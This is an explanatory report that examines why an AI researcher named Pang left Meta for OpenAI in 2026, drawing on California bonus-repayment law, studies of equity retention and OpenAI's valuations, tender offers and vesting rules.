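The law still allows an employer to recover a signing bonus, but only if the employee resigns or is fired for misconduct. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and she must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer before signing it. She must also have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of the period she is required to stay, in which case she owes nothing. If she takes the money early, the amount she owes must fall in proportion to the time she works, reach zero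 within two years and carry no interest.

For a while, the law might have applied to an older contract through an amendment or renewal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Drafting Repayment Agreements Under California's AB 692* (2026), a law firm's guide from June, explained that changes or renewals made in 2026 also had to comply. If Meta and Pang had revised his bonus agreement in the weeks before he left, he might have been able to argue that the law covered it.

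A second law, Assembly Bill 1697, removed that possibility. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1697* (2026), and it moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The bill's text, as published by CalMatters (2026), also makes the earlier version inoperative for all of 2026 and declares pending claims under it moot.

Shortly before the governor signed the bill, Rosenquist, a lawyer at the employment firm Littler, warned employers in *California's TRAP Reset* that an employee could still challenge a repayment clause on other grounds. Rosenquist added that courts had yet to decide what happens when someone signs an agreement in 2026 and amends it after the new start date. That question is unlikely to affect Pang, who left long before then.

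The repayment is fairly small compared with the stock she would lose. The hypothetical researcher owes about $6.7 million if her debt shrinks each month. A 2025 contract could have required anyone who left in the first year to repay the whole $16 million, unless another law prevented it. Even $16 million is only about a tenth of the value of the stock she loses with quarterly vesting.

### What happens when the hold disappears

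Companies seem to use stock to keep employees who are legally free to leave. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) reports that companies cut their option grants when their US state adopted a legal doctrine making it harder for employees to move to rivals. Companies increased the grants again when a state later dropped the doctrine. The cuts were largest at companies that did a lot of research and had rivals nearby, as Meta does.

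It is harder to show that unvested stock keeps people from leaving. Earlier studies had found no link between executives' unvested stock and their departures. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in a draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, suggest that other factors may have hidden a link. For example, boards may lengthen vesting periods during a boom, when executives also get the most outside offers.

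A change in accounting rules required US companies to record stock options as an expense from 2005, including old options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on the old options by letting them vest early. The published version of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) counts 723 companies that did so. Their chief executives could then leave with an average of $0.8 million more in options, about as much as they received in stock and options each year.

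The deadline for early vesting depended on when a company's financial year ended, a date chosen years before. Some companies had to act in 2005 and others in 2006. Departures rose at the first group and then, a year later, at the second, as we would expect if vesting kept people in their jobs.

When the share of options that vested early rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied between companies), chief executives' voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The increase was greater for chief executives whose options would otherwise have taken longer to vest, and for those with more valuable options.

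This is strong evidence that unvested stock can keep people from leaving. But even at the higher rate, nearly four in five chief executives stayed, so most must have had other reasons to stay.

Around the announcement of a departure, the companies' shares fell by 1.5% relative to what the market would have predicted, an average loss of $29 million. The companies then took 106 days longer to find a permanent replacement than other companies that lost a chief executive. They also raised their remaining executives' pay by 11% relative to companies that had accelerated vesting but lost nobody. In terms of the rule, they raised S after learning how much rivals were willing to pay.

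### Does stock keep people or only delay them?

For ordinary employees, stock mostly seems to postpone departures. Aldatmaz and colleagues examined US companies that gave options to much of their workforce, usually with a vesting period of about three years. During that period, annual departures fell by about 2% of the workforce. In a company that loses 20% of its staff a year and gives options to half its employees, departures among those with options would fall by about a fifth.

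Turnover fell only if the stock market had done well since the grant. This supports the idea that the options caused the fall, because options worth little should not keep anyone. But in the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier reduction. The true reversal may be larger, because some companies made a second grant that kept people longer.

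*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) looked at the timing more closely, using records of individual employees whose vesting dates were partly random. The quit rate among option holders rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. The researchers estimate that the options had delayed these departures by three to five months. Involuntary departures showed no such pattern.

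Angela Ahrendts waited even longer. In 2013 she announced that she was leaving Burberry, the fashion company, to run Apple's retail business. According to the draft by Jochem and colleagues, she stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million stock grant had vested.

Stock can also help an employer keep up with rival offers. Stanford economist Paul Oyer makes this argument in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, where he examines why large companies give stock options to ordinary staff, who can barely affect the share price. An employee who creates $1 million in value for a giant company may gain less than a dollar through her own options (Chang, 2001).

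Oyer argues that share prices and outside offers often rise together. When an industry booms, rivals offer more, but the employee's stock is also worth more, so she has less reason to move. When the boom ends, the stock and the rival offers both fall, and the company does not have to cut anyone's salary. It also avoids renegotiating pay each time the market changes.

A study of actual grants is consistent with this. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer compared companies' grants to middle managers with what different theories would predict. The grants made sense as a way to keep staff or to attract people who were optimistic about the company, but not as a way to get people to work harder.

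Oyer's mechanism probably works less well for Meta's AI researchers. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so its share price can fall while demand for people who can train large models keeps rising. Chang gives the example of a financial company's website manager, whose outside offers depend on the technology industry, so his employer's shares do little to match them. In Oyer's model, the employer may then have to pay him more than the market rate from the start. Meta's nine-figure packages somewhat resemble this, although Oyer was not writing about sums of that size.

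### How far the studies apply to star researchers

These studies show that people respond to vesting dates, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular AI researcher was to leave. They average over hundreds of companies or large numbers of employees, while Meta's most expensive recruits numbered a few dozen at most and could each negotiate individually.

The chief executives are the closest comparison because they were also well paid, hard to replace and wanted by other companies. But they had an average of $0.8 million at stake, while the hypothetical researcher would lose more than $100 million under any of the vesting schedules. Having over 100 times as much at stake may not hold her 100 times as strongly, because rivals may also be prepared to pay far more for her.

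Ordinary employees are a worse comparison because few of them have a rival employer eager to replace everything they would lose, so their P is usually not much more than the new salary. When several large AI companies compete to hire a star researcher, P can be big enough to cancel the hold of her unvested stock completely.

Jochem and colleagues also found in their draft that, at high-performing companies, early vesting made it more likely that several top executives would leave together. AI researchers often move in groups too, as Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai did when they left OpenAI for Meta. If a new employer gives one person a make-whole award, the old employer may therefore lose several people.

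Delaying someone's departure even briefly can be worth paying for. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that stock may still be a good investment for a company that especially needs to keep people for a limited time. Zuckerberg wanted MSL to reach the frontier within a year or two, so keeping the person running the training systems for a few more months could be enough to finish a large model before a successor takes over.

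## What could OpenAI offer against a package of that size?

OpenAI disclosed neither Pang's title nor his pay. Nobody outside the deal knows whether OpenAI compensated him for the stock he lost at Meta, or how his new package compared with the old one. OpenAI's general pay practices are better documented. It gave staff a great deal of stock, and although the company was private, its valuation had more than doubled in the year before Pang joined. New recruits no longer had to work for a minimum period before any of their stock vested.

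### Stock in a company that is not listed

Once their RSUs vest, Meta employees can sell the shares on the stock exchange whenever the company allows staff to trade. OpenAI's shares are not listed on an exchange, so their price comes from occasional deals with investors, and employees mostly have to wait for a tender offer to sell. This is a sale that a private company organises for its staff. The company sets a price and usually a limit per person, and each employee decides how much to sell.

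OpenAI held a $1.5 billion tender offer in 2024, a $6.6 billion one in October 2025 and one of about $7 billion in August 2026. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in the earlier sales. In August OpenAI itself bought them from current and former employees, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Unlike a sale to outside investors, a buyback uses OpenAI's own cash, which it could have spent on chips.

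More than 600 people sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026). Those 75 people received $2.25 billion, about a third of the $6.6 billion total. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion at the time, not the $852 billion in the headline.

Fortune (2025) noted that such a sale could help OpenAI's staff turn down Meta's nine-figure offers. An employee with $30 million has less reason to move for money, although she can also better afford to leave. OpenAI had been willing to let staff sell more than $10 billion of stock, but they sold much less. Many probably expected the price to rise, and it did within five months.

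The limit on how much stock each person can sell matters more to someone with a very large package. The hypothetical researcher in the previous section lost $157.5 million in Meta stock by leaving after seven months. If OpenAI replaced all of it with its own stock and kept the $30 million limit, she would need six tender offers to sell everything, even if the share price didn't rise. OpenAI's last two tender offers were ten months apart.

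### Could OpenAI afford another $200 million package?

OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The average was about $1.5 million per employee, which implies a staff of about 4,000. The Information found only about 3,000 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their employer, which would put the average at $2 million. LinkedIn probably misses some staff, so the lower average is more plausible.

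If Pang's Meta package ran for four years, it averaged $50 million a year. That is about 33 times OpenAI's average stock pay but less than 1% of its $6 billion stock pay bill, so OpenAI could have matched it without much effect on its total costs. Dozens of people at OpenAI had just sold $30 million of stock each, so a package that size might also have caused less resentment there than at Apple, where Pang would have earned far more than his boss's boss.

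Stock pay also suits a company short of cash. OpenAI pays for a grant by issuing new shares, which slightly reduces every existing shareholder's stake. The $6 billion was 1.2% of OpenAI's value in October 2025.

### What a grant from February 2026 would be worth now

On 19 February 2026, six days before news of Pang's move broke, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* put OpenAI's "pre-money" value at $730 billion. A pre-money value is what investors agree a company is worth before they put in new cash. OpenAI eventually raised $122 billion in that round, bringing its "post-money" value, which includes the new cash, to $852 billion.

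An employee who received OpenAI stock in February had made nothing on it by the end of March, even though the company's valuation had risen 17%. Suppose OpenAI had 730 million shares at $1,000 each and gave her 40,000 of them, worth $40 million. The new investors then bought 122 million new shares at the same price. The company was now worth $852 billion and had 852 million shares, so each share was still worth $1,000.

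In November 2026 OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. With 852 million shares, that valuation works out to about $1,467 a share. The next table shows what her whole grant would be worth at this and other valuations.

| OpenAI's value | Price of an imaginary share | Her 40,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
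| $730 billion before new money (February 2026) | $1,000 | $40 million |
| $852 billion after new money (March 2026), and in the August tender offer | $1,000 | $40 million |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $1,467 | $59 million |
| $1.4 trillion (OpenAI's target in September 2026) | $1,643 | $66 million |
| $426 billion (half the March value) | $500 | $20 million |

The calculation treats $1.25 trillion as a pre-money value. If the $1.25 trillion already includes the $11 billion, her grant is worth about $500,000 less. The calculation also leaves out shares that OpenAI has since issued to staff or bought back. Dividing $1.25 trillion by $730 billion would be a much larger error and would put her grant at $68 million.

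Most of the $59 million isn't hers yet. If she joined at the start of March and her stock vests quarterly over four years, she had received three of 16 instalments by early December, worth $11 million at the November price. If the rules allowed newcomers to take part in the August tender offer, she could have sold only the first instalment, for exactly what it was worth when she joined.

Earlier recruits did much better. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). A $40 million grant at that price would have grown to about $97 million by February 2026, before dilution from newly issued shares. OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.1 trillion for a recruit who joined in February to make the same gain.

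The more a recruit expects OpenAI's share price to rise, the less stock OpenAI has to offer her. The hypothetical researcher would give up about $168 million by leaving Meta, counting her salary and the bonus she has to repay. If she expects OpenAI's share price to stay flat, OpenAI would have to offer $168 million in pay over the next 41 months to match that. If she expects the stock to be worth 45% more by the time she receives it, about $116 million would be enough. If she expects it to lose a quarter of its value, OpenAI would have to offer $224 million. This fits well with Oyer and Schaefer's finding that stock grants make sense as a way to attract optimists, since optimists are the cheapest people for OpenAI to hire.

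### Few buyers and no listing yet

Investor support for the $1.25 trillion valuation is weak. In September 2026, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). When too few investors were interested, OpenAI cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured only about $11 billion and had given investors more time. One financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

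Landymore (2026), drawing on the same report, wrote in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before.

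The $11 billion buys less than 1% of the company. It shows that some investors would pay the November price for a small stake, but it doesn't show that thousands of employees could all sell at that price.

A stock-market listing would give employees a regular way to sell their shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), sending the regulator a draft prospectus without publishing it. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half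 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Even then, someone who joined with Pang in February 2026 may have to wait longer, because companies usually stop employees from selling shares for several months after a listing. Depending on the terms of her grant, she may also owe income tax on shares as soon as they become hers, even if she can't sell them.

OpenAI has its own reasons to go public. Amazon promised $50 billion of the $122 billion round, but $35 billion of that depends on an IPO or a technical milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If the IPO is delayed again, OpenAI could hold another tender offer, but it paid for the last one itself, and that would be harder to repeat while it is losing more than $13 billion a quarter and struggling to attract investors.

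Meta's shares carried less of this risk. Their price could also fall, but a Meta employee could always find a buyer for her vested stock. A careful recruit would therefore value $40 million of OpenAI stock below $40 million of Meta stock, unless she was confident that OpenAI would grow faster.

### How OpenAI changed its vesting rules

Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025 put OpenAI under pressure to pay more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, promised staff that the company would "recalibrate" pay.

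OpenAI had already made its stock easier to earn by cutting its vesting cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025, as Nusca noted. That was two months before Meta's offers became public. Zuckerberg had been meeting researchers for some time by then, but the cut was probably a response to competition in general. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly made a similar change that summer.

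In December 2025 OpenAI told staff that it was ending its vesting cliff altogether. According to the Wall Street Journal, the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any stock. Nusca attributed the change to competition for talent. Both explanations may be true, since a recruit with several good offers would prefer the one with less risk.

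Suppose a recruit receives a $40 million stock grant that vests over four years, quarterly after any cliff, and the share price stays flat. The table shows how much she keeps if she leaves early.

| She leaves after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | nothing | nothing | $2.5 million |
| 8 months | nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| 13 months | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

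The change was especially useful to someone in Pang's position. If his Meta contract had a one-year cliff, a second one at OpenAI would have left him without any stock for 19 months. With quarterly vesting and no cliff, he would have received his first OpenAI stock after about three months. OpenAI may also have negotiated special terms with him, as companies often do with senior recruits.

Ending the cliff also makes it easier to leave OpenAI. With a twelve-month cliff, an employee who gets a rival offer in her eleventh month can collect $10 million by staying a few more weeks. Without the cliff, waiting for the next vesting date brings her at most $2.5 million.

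### Chips and the work itself

Top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Some also worry that AI systems will eventually do much of their work, so they want to earn as much as they can while their skills are scarce. Pre-IPO stock in OpenAI or Anthropic particularly appeals to them.

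OpenAI could offer an infrastructure specialist plenty of work. Verdict reported that, as part of its 2026 funding round, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. It also continued to use Microsoft's data centres, and Nvidia was one of its largest new investors.

A company that trains models on several makes of chip needs software that runs well on all of them. Pang's team at Apple built such software, AXLearn, which makes him an obvious hire for OpenAI. OpenAI has not disclosed his duties, though, so it is only a guess that he works on this problem.

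### How many people OpenAI had hired from Meta

At OpenAI, Pang joined a large group of former Meta employees. The Information counted about 630 of them in late 2025, roughly a fifth of the OpenAI staff it found on LinkedIn. They had their own Slack channel. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had spent a decade at Meta and run Facebook. At her first company-wide meeting, in the summer of 2025, she tried to reassure staff that she didn't want to repeat her time there.

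Axios wrote that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some of them for OpenAI. This gives some support to the idea that Pang's hire may have been part of a campaign to take people from Meta, which had already taken many from OpenAI.

But the 630 include anyone who had ever worked at Meta, even if they worked elsewhere before joining OpenAI. Meta is one of Silicon Valley's largest employers, so any company that grows quickly nearby will hire many former Meta employees. The Information also focused mostly on what these hires meant for OpenAI's business, which was adopting Meta's methods for gaining users and revenue. Pang builds training systems and had spent only seven months at Meta after nearly two decades at Google and Apple.

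More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Pang has at least as much in common with them as with the hires from Meta. He has worked at both companies, so his hire would fit a story about OpenAI raiding Apple almost as well as one about it raiding Meta.

### Who has joined and left since

OpenAI later recruited Noam Shazeer, who left Google in 2026. He co-invented the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI soon after Shazeer joined. She had said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The Information reported that she would work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones.

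These moves suggest that OpenAI was looking for exceptional people wherever it could find them. They also show that it could still attract them after its valuation passed $800 billion, when new recruits could expect less growth than those who had joined a year earlier.

OpenAI lost people too. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned in early 2026. In late August he joined Meta, where he reports to Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder who had gone back to OpenAI, has also left.

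Metz's second stint at OpenAI lasted less than eight months, about as long as Pang's time at Meta. Under the old twelve-month cliff, Metz would have left without any stock from his new grant. Under the rules in force since December 2025, he could probably keep several months' worth. His contract is private and Meta may have paid him for whatever he lost, so we can't tell whether the change affected his decision. But his departure shows that OpenAI's stock was not enough to keep everyone, even with an IPO in prospect.

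Some senior managers left in the same period. Simo stepped down from her product role in July 2026 to focus on her health. Denise Dresser, the revenue chief, resigned in August after eight months, two days after Brad Lightcap, a longtime executive, announced he was leaving. The Next Web reported that the departures worried some investors, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said such turnover was not "actually that atypical".

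Other AI companies also lost expensive people quickly. Four Thinking Machines co-founders left within a year, and Google lost Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic at about the same time as it lost Shazeer. Axios described the leading AI companies as a single ecosystem in which rivals invest in each other, buy each other's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers. In that market, OpenAI could hire Pang from Meta in February and lose Metz to Meta in August without either company having a lasting advantage in pay.

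### Apple's lawsuit over recruiting

Hiring from rivals can also lead to legal trouble. Apple is suing OpenAI over how it recruited Apple staff. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires.

An interviewer who knows a codename could use it to ask about a specific unreleased project. The candidate might also assume that the interviewer already knows the details, and speak more freely. Whether OpenAI's recruiters did this is for the court to decide.

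California's ban on non-compete agreements does not protect OpenAI from a claim like this. OpenAI hired Pang from Meta, not Apple, but he would still have had to keep what he had learned at both companies confidential. That limits how much of his recent experience OpenAI could legally use.

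## What is known about why Pang left?

Pang has not publicly explained why he left Meta, and neither company has given a reason. Most of the evidence comes from one news report and its retellings. It fits at least four explanations: OpenAI made him a better offer, he preferred the work there, he disliked conditions at MSL, or he thought his job at Meta was done. More than one of these may be true.

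### What The Information reported

The Information's sources said OpenAI recruited Pang aggressively for several months. If "several" means at least three, OpenAI first approached him by mid-November 2025, about four months after he joined Meta. He may have refused at first, or the two sides may have spent the time negotiating, but either way he probably didn't leave on impulse.

The only known remarks by Pang about his job at Meta come from the same report, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026). Before he left, he reportedly told colleagues that he was happy there and that Meta's infrastructure was in good shape. The article doesn't say when he made the remarks or to which colleagues. It also says Meta invested $29 billion in Scale AI, which is roughly the value of the whole company at the price Meta paid for its 49% stake. That mistake is unrelated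 to Pang, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of a second-hand summary.

The remarks are weak evidence against the idea that Pang was unhappy, and even a recording of the conversation would be hard to interpret. Someone considering a rival's offer has good reason to tell colleagues that he is happy, because saying otherwise would alarm his team and might reach his boss. But Pang may also have meant it and left for an offer he liked more.

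Meta and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the move. This reveals little about why Pang left, because reporters often allow only a few hours for a reply, and OpenAI had already confirmed the hire to The Information. Meta says little about other departures too. It declined to comment when Andrew Tulloch told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving, and Tulloch did not respond to questions, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

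Pang's role at OpenAI might offer a clue to why he left, but little is known about it. Observer wrote in February that he was widely expected to continue working on foundation models and superintelligence research. A few months later, CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) stated that he would work on both, as a member of the technical staff without an official title. CRN, a trade publication for companies that resell technology, may have had its own source, but its wording is so close to Observer's that it may have just restated the expectation as fact. The article also calls Pang the former head of MSL, but Alexandr Wang held that job.

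### Did OpenAI make him a better offer?

Money is an obvious possible reason. OpenAI pursued Pang for months, and Observer inferred that his package was "likely substantial". He had also left Apple after Meta made him a very large offer, which Apple did not try to match. OpenAI's stock had risen quickly, and the company dropped its vesting cliff in December 2025, when it was probably already talking to him.

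Outlook Business described Pang's Meta package as contingent on specific milestones. If he doubted that he or Meta would reach them, a much smaller package from OpenAI could have seemed worth more to him.

There is no direct evidence of what OpenAI offered Pang, and no figure has been reported, although reporters learned roughly what Meta was paying him within days of his departure from Apple. A long pursuit could even suggest that he left for reasons other than money, since OpenAI could have offered him a very large package in the first week. His move from Apple is also an imperfect precedent, because Apple's doubts about his team's models may have given him a reason to leave unrelated to pay.

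Researchers in general care about money, including many who already have plenty. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with large stock holdings often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. Some researchers also have a reason to take a good offer now because they fear that AI will weaken their bargaining power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly expressed concern that new recruits are joining his company for the money rather than its mission.

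Shulman's clients come to her to talk about money, so she probably hears about it more often than their colleagues do. A worry about future earnings could just as easily have led Pang to stay at Meta, because his package would have paid him for years if he kept the job and met its conditions.

### Did he prefer the work at OpenAI?

Axios reported that status, ambition and ideological differences can matter as much to researchers as money, alongside computing power, influence and technical freedom. One recruiter said researchers were motivated partly by money and partly by "some ego about changing the world".

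Brendan Gregg, an engineer who specialises in making data centres more efficient, joined OpenAI in the same month as Pang and did explain his decision. In *Why I joined OpenAI*, Gregg (2026) wrote that the fast-growing cost of AI data centres calls for performance engineering unlike any before. He would start with ChatGPT's performance and hoped to invent new ways to find larger savings faster. He called the job "the opportunity of a lifetime" and cited the environmental benefit of using less hardware.

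Gregg's work is fairly close to Pang's, since both try to get more out of large clusters. His post shows that an infrastructure specialist could find OpenAI attractive for the engineering problems alone. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, gave a related reason for joining OpenAI in 2026. According to CRN, he wanted access to the newest models and research to build an agent that even his mother could use. These public statements may leave out pay, since people announcing a new job rarely say they took it for the money.

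It is less clear that OpenAI could offer Pang something Meta couldn't. Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so he had plenty of chips and difficult problems to work on. Influence is a more plausible difference. He had led the whole foundation models team at Apple, but at Meta he was responsible for infrastructure, and other people led MSL Infra and Meta Compute. If CRN is right about his new role, he may also have wanted to work on models again.

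OpenAI has not announced a senior position for Pang, but that doesn't show that his role is junior. CRN reports that Steinberger, whom OpenAI hired to lead work on personal agents, has no official title and calls himself a member of technical staff.

Jiahui Yu, who had worked on models that handle images and video as well as text, left MSL in August 2026 and gave a reason that had little to do with Meta or OpenAI. According to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), he had come to believe that very few people were exploring a problem vital to humanity's future, and he wanted to start a company to work on it full time. He did not say what the problem was. Departing employees tend to be polite in public, so his post doesn't rule out complaints about Meta. Pang's case differs because he went to a direct competitor.

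### What was happening inside MSL?

Pang's seven months at Meta were turbulent, but no source ties the following events to his decision to leave. Wang split MSL into four groups in August 2025, about a month after Pang arrived. Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division in October, and Zuckerberg created Meta Compute in January 2026. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left between the job cuts and the creation of Meta Compute, and then criticised the company's AI leadership in an interview.

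The job cuts were the largest disruption. Meta cut 600 jobs at MSL, which had about 3,000 employees in 2025. That was about a fifth of its jobs if the count came before the cuts, or about a sixth if it came after. Meta confirmed the cuts, and Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that the company encouraged affected staff to apply for other roles there.

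Wang told staff in a memo that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing" and have more scope and impact. TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations* described the aim of the cuts as less bureaucracy and a flatter organisation. Semafor's *Meta to lay off 600 workers from its AI division* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had been worried that Meta's AI investments were not leading to rapid progress.

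How the cuts affected Pang depends on where he worked. Meta cut jobs in FAIR, product teams and AI infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, which continued to hire (Nusca, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, 2025). Many of the highly paid recent recruits worked in TBD Lab, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). If the unofficial organisation chart is right, Pang was one of them and his own group lost nobody, though he would still have relied on infrastructure teams elsewhere in MSL that lost people. If he worked in MSL Infra instead, he may have lost colleagues or had to choose whom to dismiss.

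It is hard to say how Pang would have felt about a smaller organisation. It can mean more work and worse morale, but it can also mean fewer meetings and more control, as Wang promised, which some engineers would welcome.

### LeCun's exit and his criticism of Wang

LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 as the founding director of FAIR. In November 2025 he told colleagues that he planned to leave and launch a start-up, according to Fortune (2025), which cited the Financial Times. He explained his decision in a Financial Times interview that other outlets covered in early January, about six weeks before Pang left.

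LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said Wang had no experience of research or of "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher". This is a serious complaint because Wang's job includes keeping researchers. But LeCun also said Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know.

Accounts differ on how much control Wang had over LeCun. Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, wrote that Wang ended up bossing LeCun around and that LeCun's relationship with Zuckerberg had become increasingly strained. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, reported that LeCun briefly reported directly to Wang but said Wang did not actively direct his work. So LeCun probably objected more to reporting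 to Wang than to any particular order.

LeCun's main disagreement with Meta was about science. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he complained that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". His start-up builds on V-JEPA, a design he created at Meta that uses video and spatial data to learn how the physical world behaves. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) presented this disagreement as central to his outburst.

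Unlike LeCun, Pang almost certainly didn't leave because of doubts about language models. He had led a language-model team at Apple, and he left Meta for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

LeCun said that the published test results for Llama 4 had been "fudged a little bit", with different versions of the model used for different tests. He said Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. According to LeCun, many people had already left, and "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave".

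LeCun's prediction fits Meta's longer-serving AI staff much better than it fits Pang, even though Pang left soon after LeCun made it. LeCun was talking about the aftermath of Llama 4, which Meta released three months before Pang arrived. Pang had no part in that failure and was one of the people hired to fix it.

LeCun's criticism is still useful as a first-hand account of tension at the top of Meta's AI organisation. He had worked there for more than a decade and spoke on the record. But he was not neutral, because he had just lost influence to Wang and was launching a company based on the opposite technical approach.

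### Did he think the job was done?

Another possibility, based on Pang's remark about Meta's infrastructure, is that he joined to build training systems and felt free to move on once they were in good shape. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, less than two months after he left, so its training systems must have been working reasonably well by then.

A departing manager would also make a remark like this to reassure his team. Even if the infrastructure was in good shape, it still needed work, because Meta was buying more chips and expanding its data centres, and larger clusters bring new faults and bottlenecks.

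Pang's career doesn't fit this explanation very well either. He worked on Zanzibar for about five years, then moved to other work within Google. He later stayed at Apple for almost four years. If he considered the job at Meta done after seven months, he must have defined it much more narrowly than his earlier jobs, or than his multi-year package implied.

This explanation is also incomplete without one of the others. Good infrastructure may have made it easier for Pang to leave Meta, but it doesn't explain why he chose OpenAI over a new project at Meta, a start-up or time off.

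### Was he fleeing a bad culture?

Pang's departure from Meta despite a $200 million pay package does not show that he was desperate to leave. There is no evidence that he took a large financial loss, or that only misery could have persuaded him to accept one.

The first assumption fails if OpenAI made a big enough offer. The hypothetical researcher gives up about $168 million by leaving after seven months, so an offer of $170 million over the same period would leave her slightly richer. An outsider who doesn't know the offer can't tell from her resignation whether she lost money.

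Even if she does take a large loss, she may not have been miserable at Meta. She might dislike her manager there, or she might like Meta but find the work at OpenAI far more exciting. Either reason would make her willing to accept less money, and outsiders couldn't tell which it was.

The argument also depends on the assumption that Meta's problems affected Pang. Reorganisations and layoffs make some people leave, and Meta's months of upheaval overlapped with OpenAI's pursuit of him. But OpenAI was also becoming more attractive during that time.

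| Date | At Meta | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Wang splits MSL into four groups. | |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs. | Staff sell $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. |
| November 2025 | LeCun tells colleagues he plans to leave. | |
| December 2025 | | OpenAI ends its vesting cliff. |
| January 2026 | Zuckerberg creates Meta Compute, and LeCun criticises Wang in public. | |
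| February 2026 | Pang leaves. | Investors are set to value the company at $730 billion before new money. |

The timing of Pang's departure is about equally consistent with turmoil at Meta pushing him out and a better offer drawing him away. Knowing when he first took OpenAI's approach seriously would help distinguish between the two. If he had refused for months and then agreed just after a particular change at Meta, there would be a stronger case that he left because of bad conditions there.

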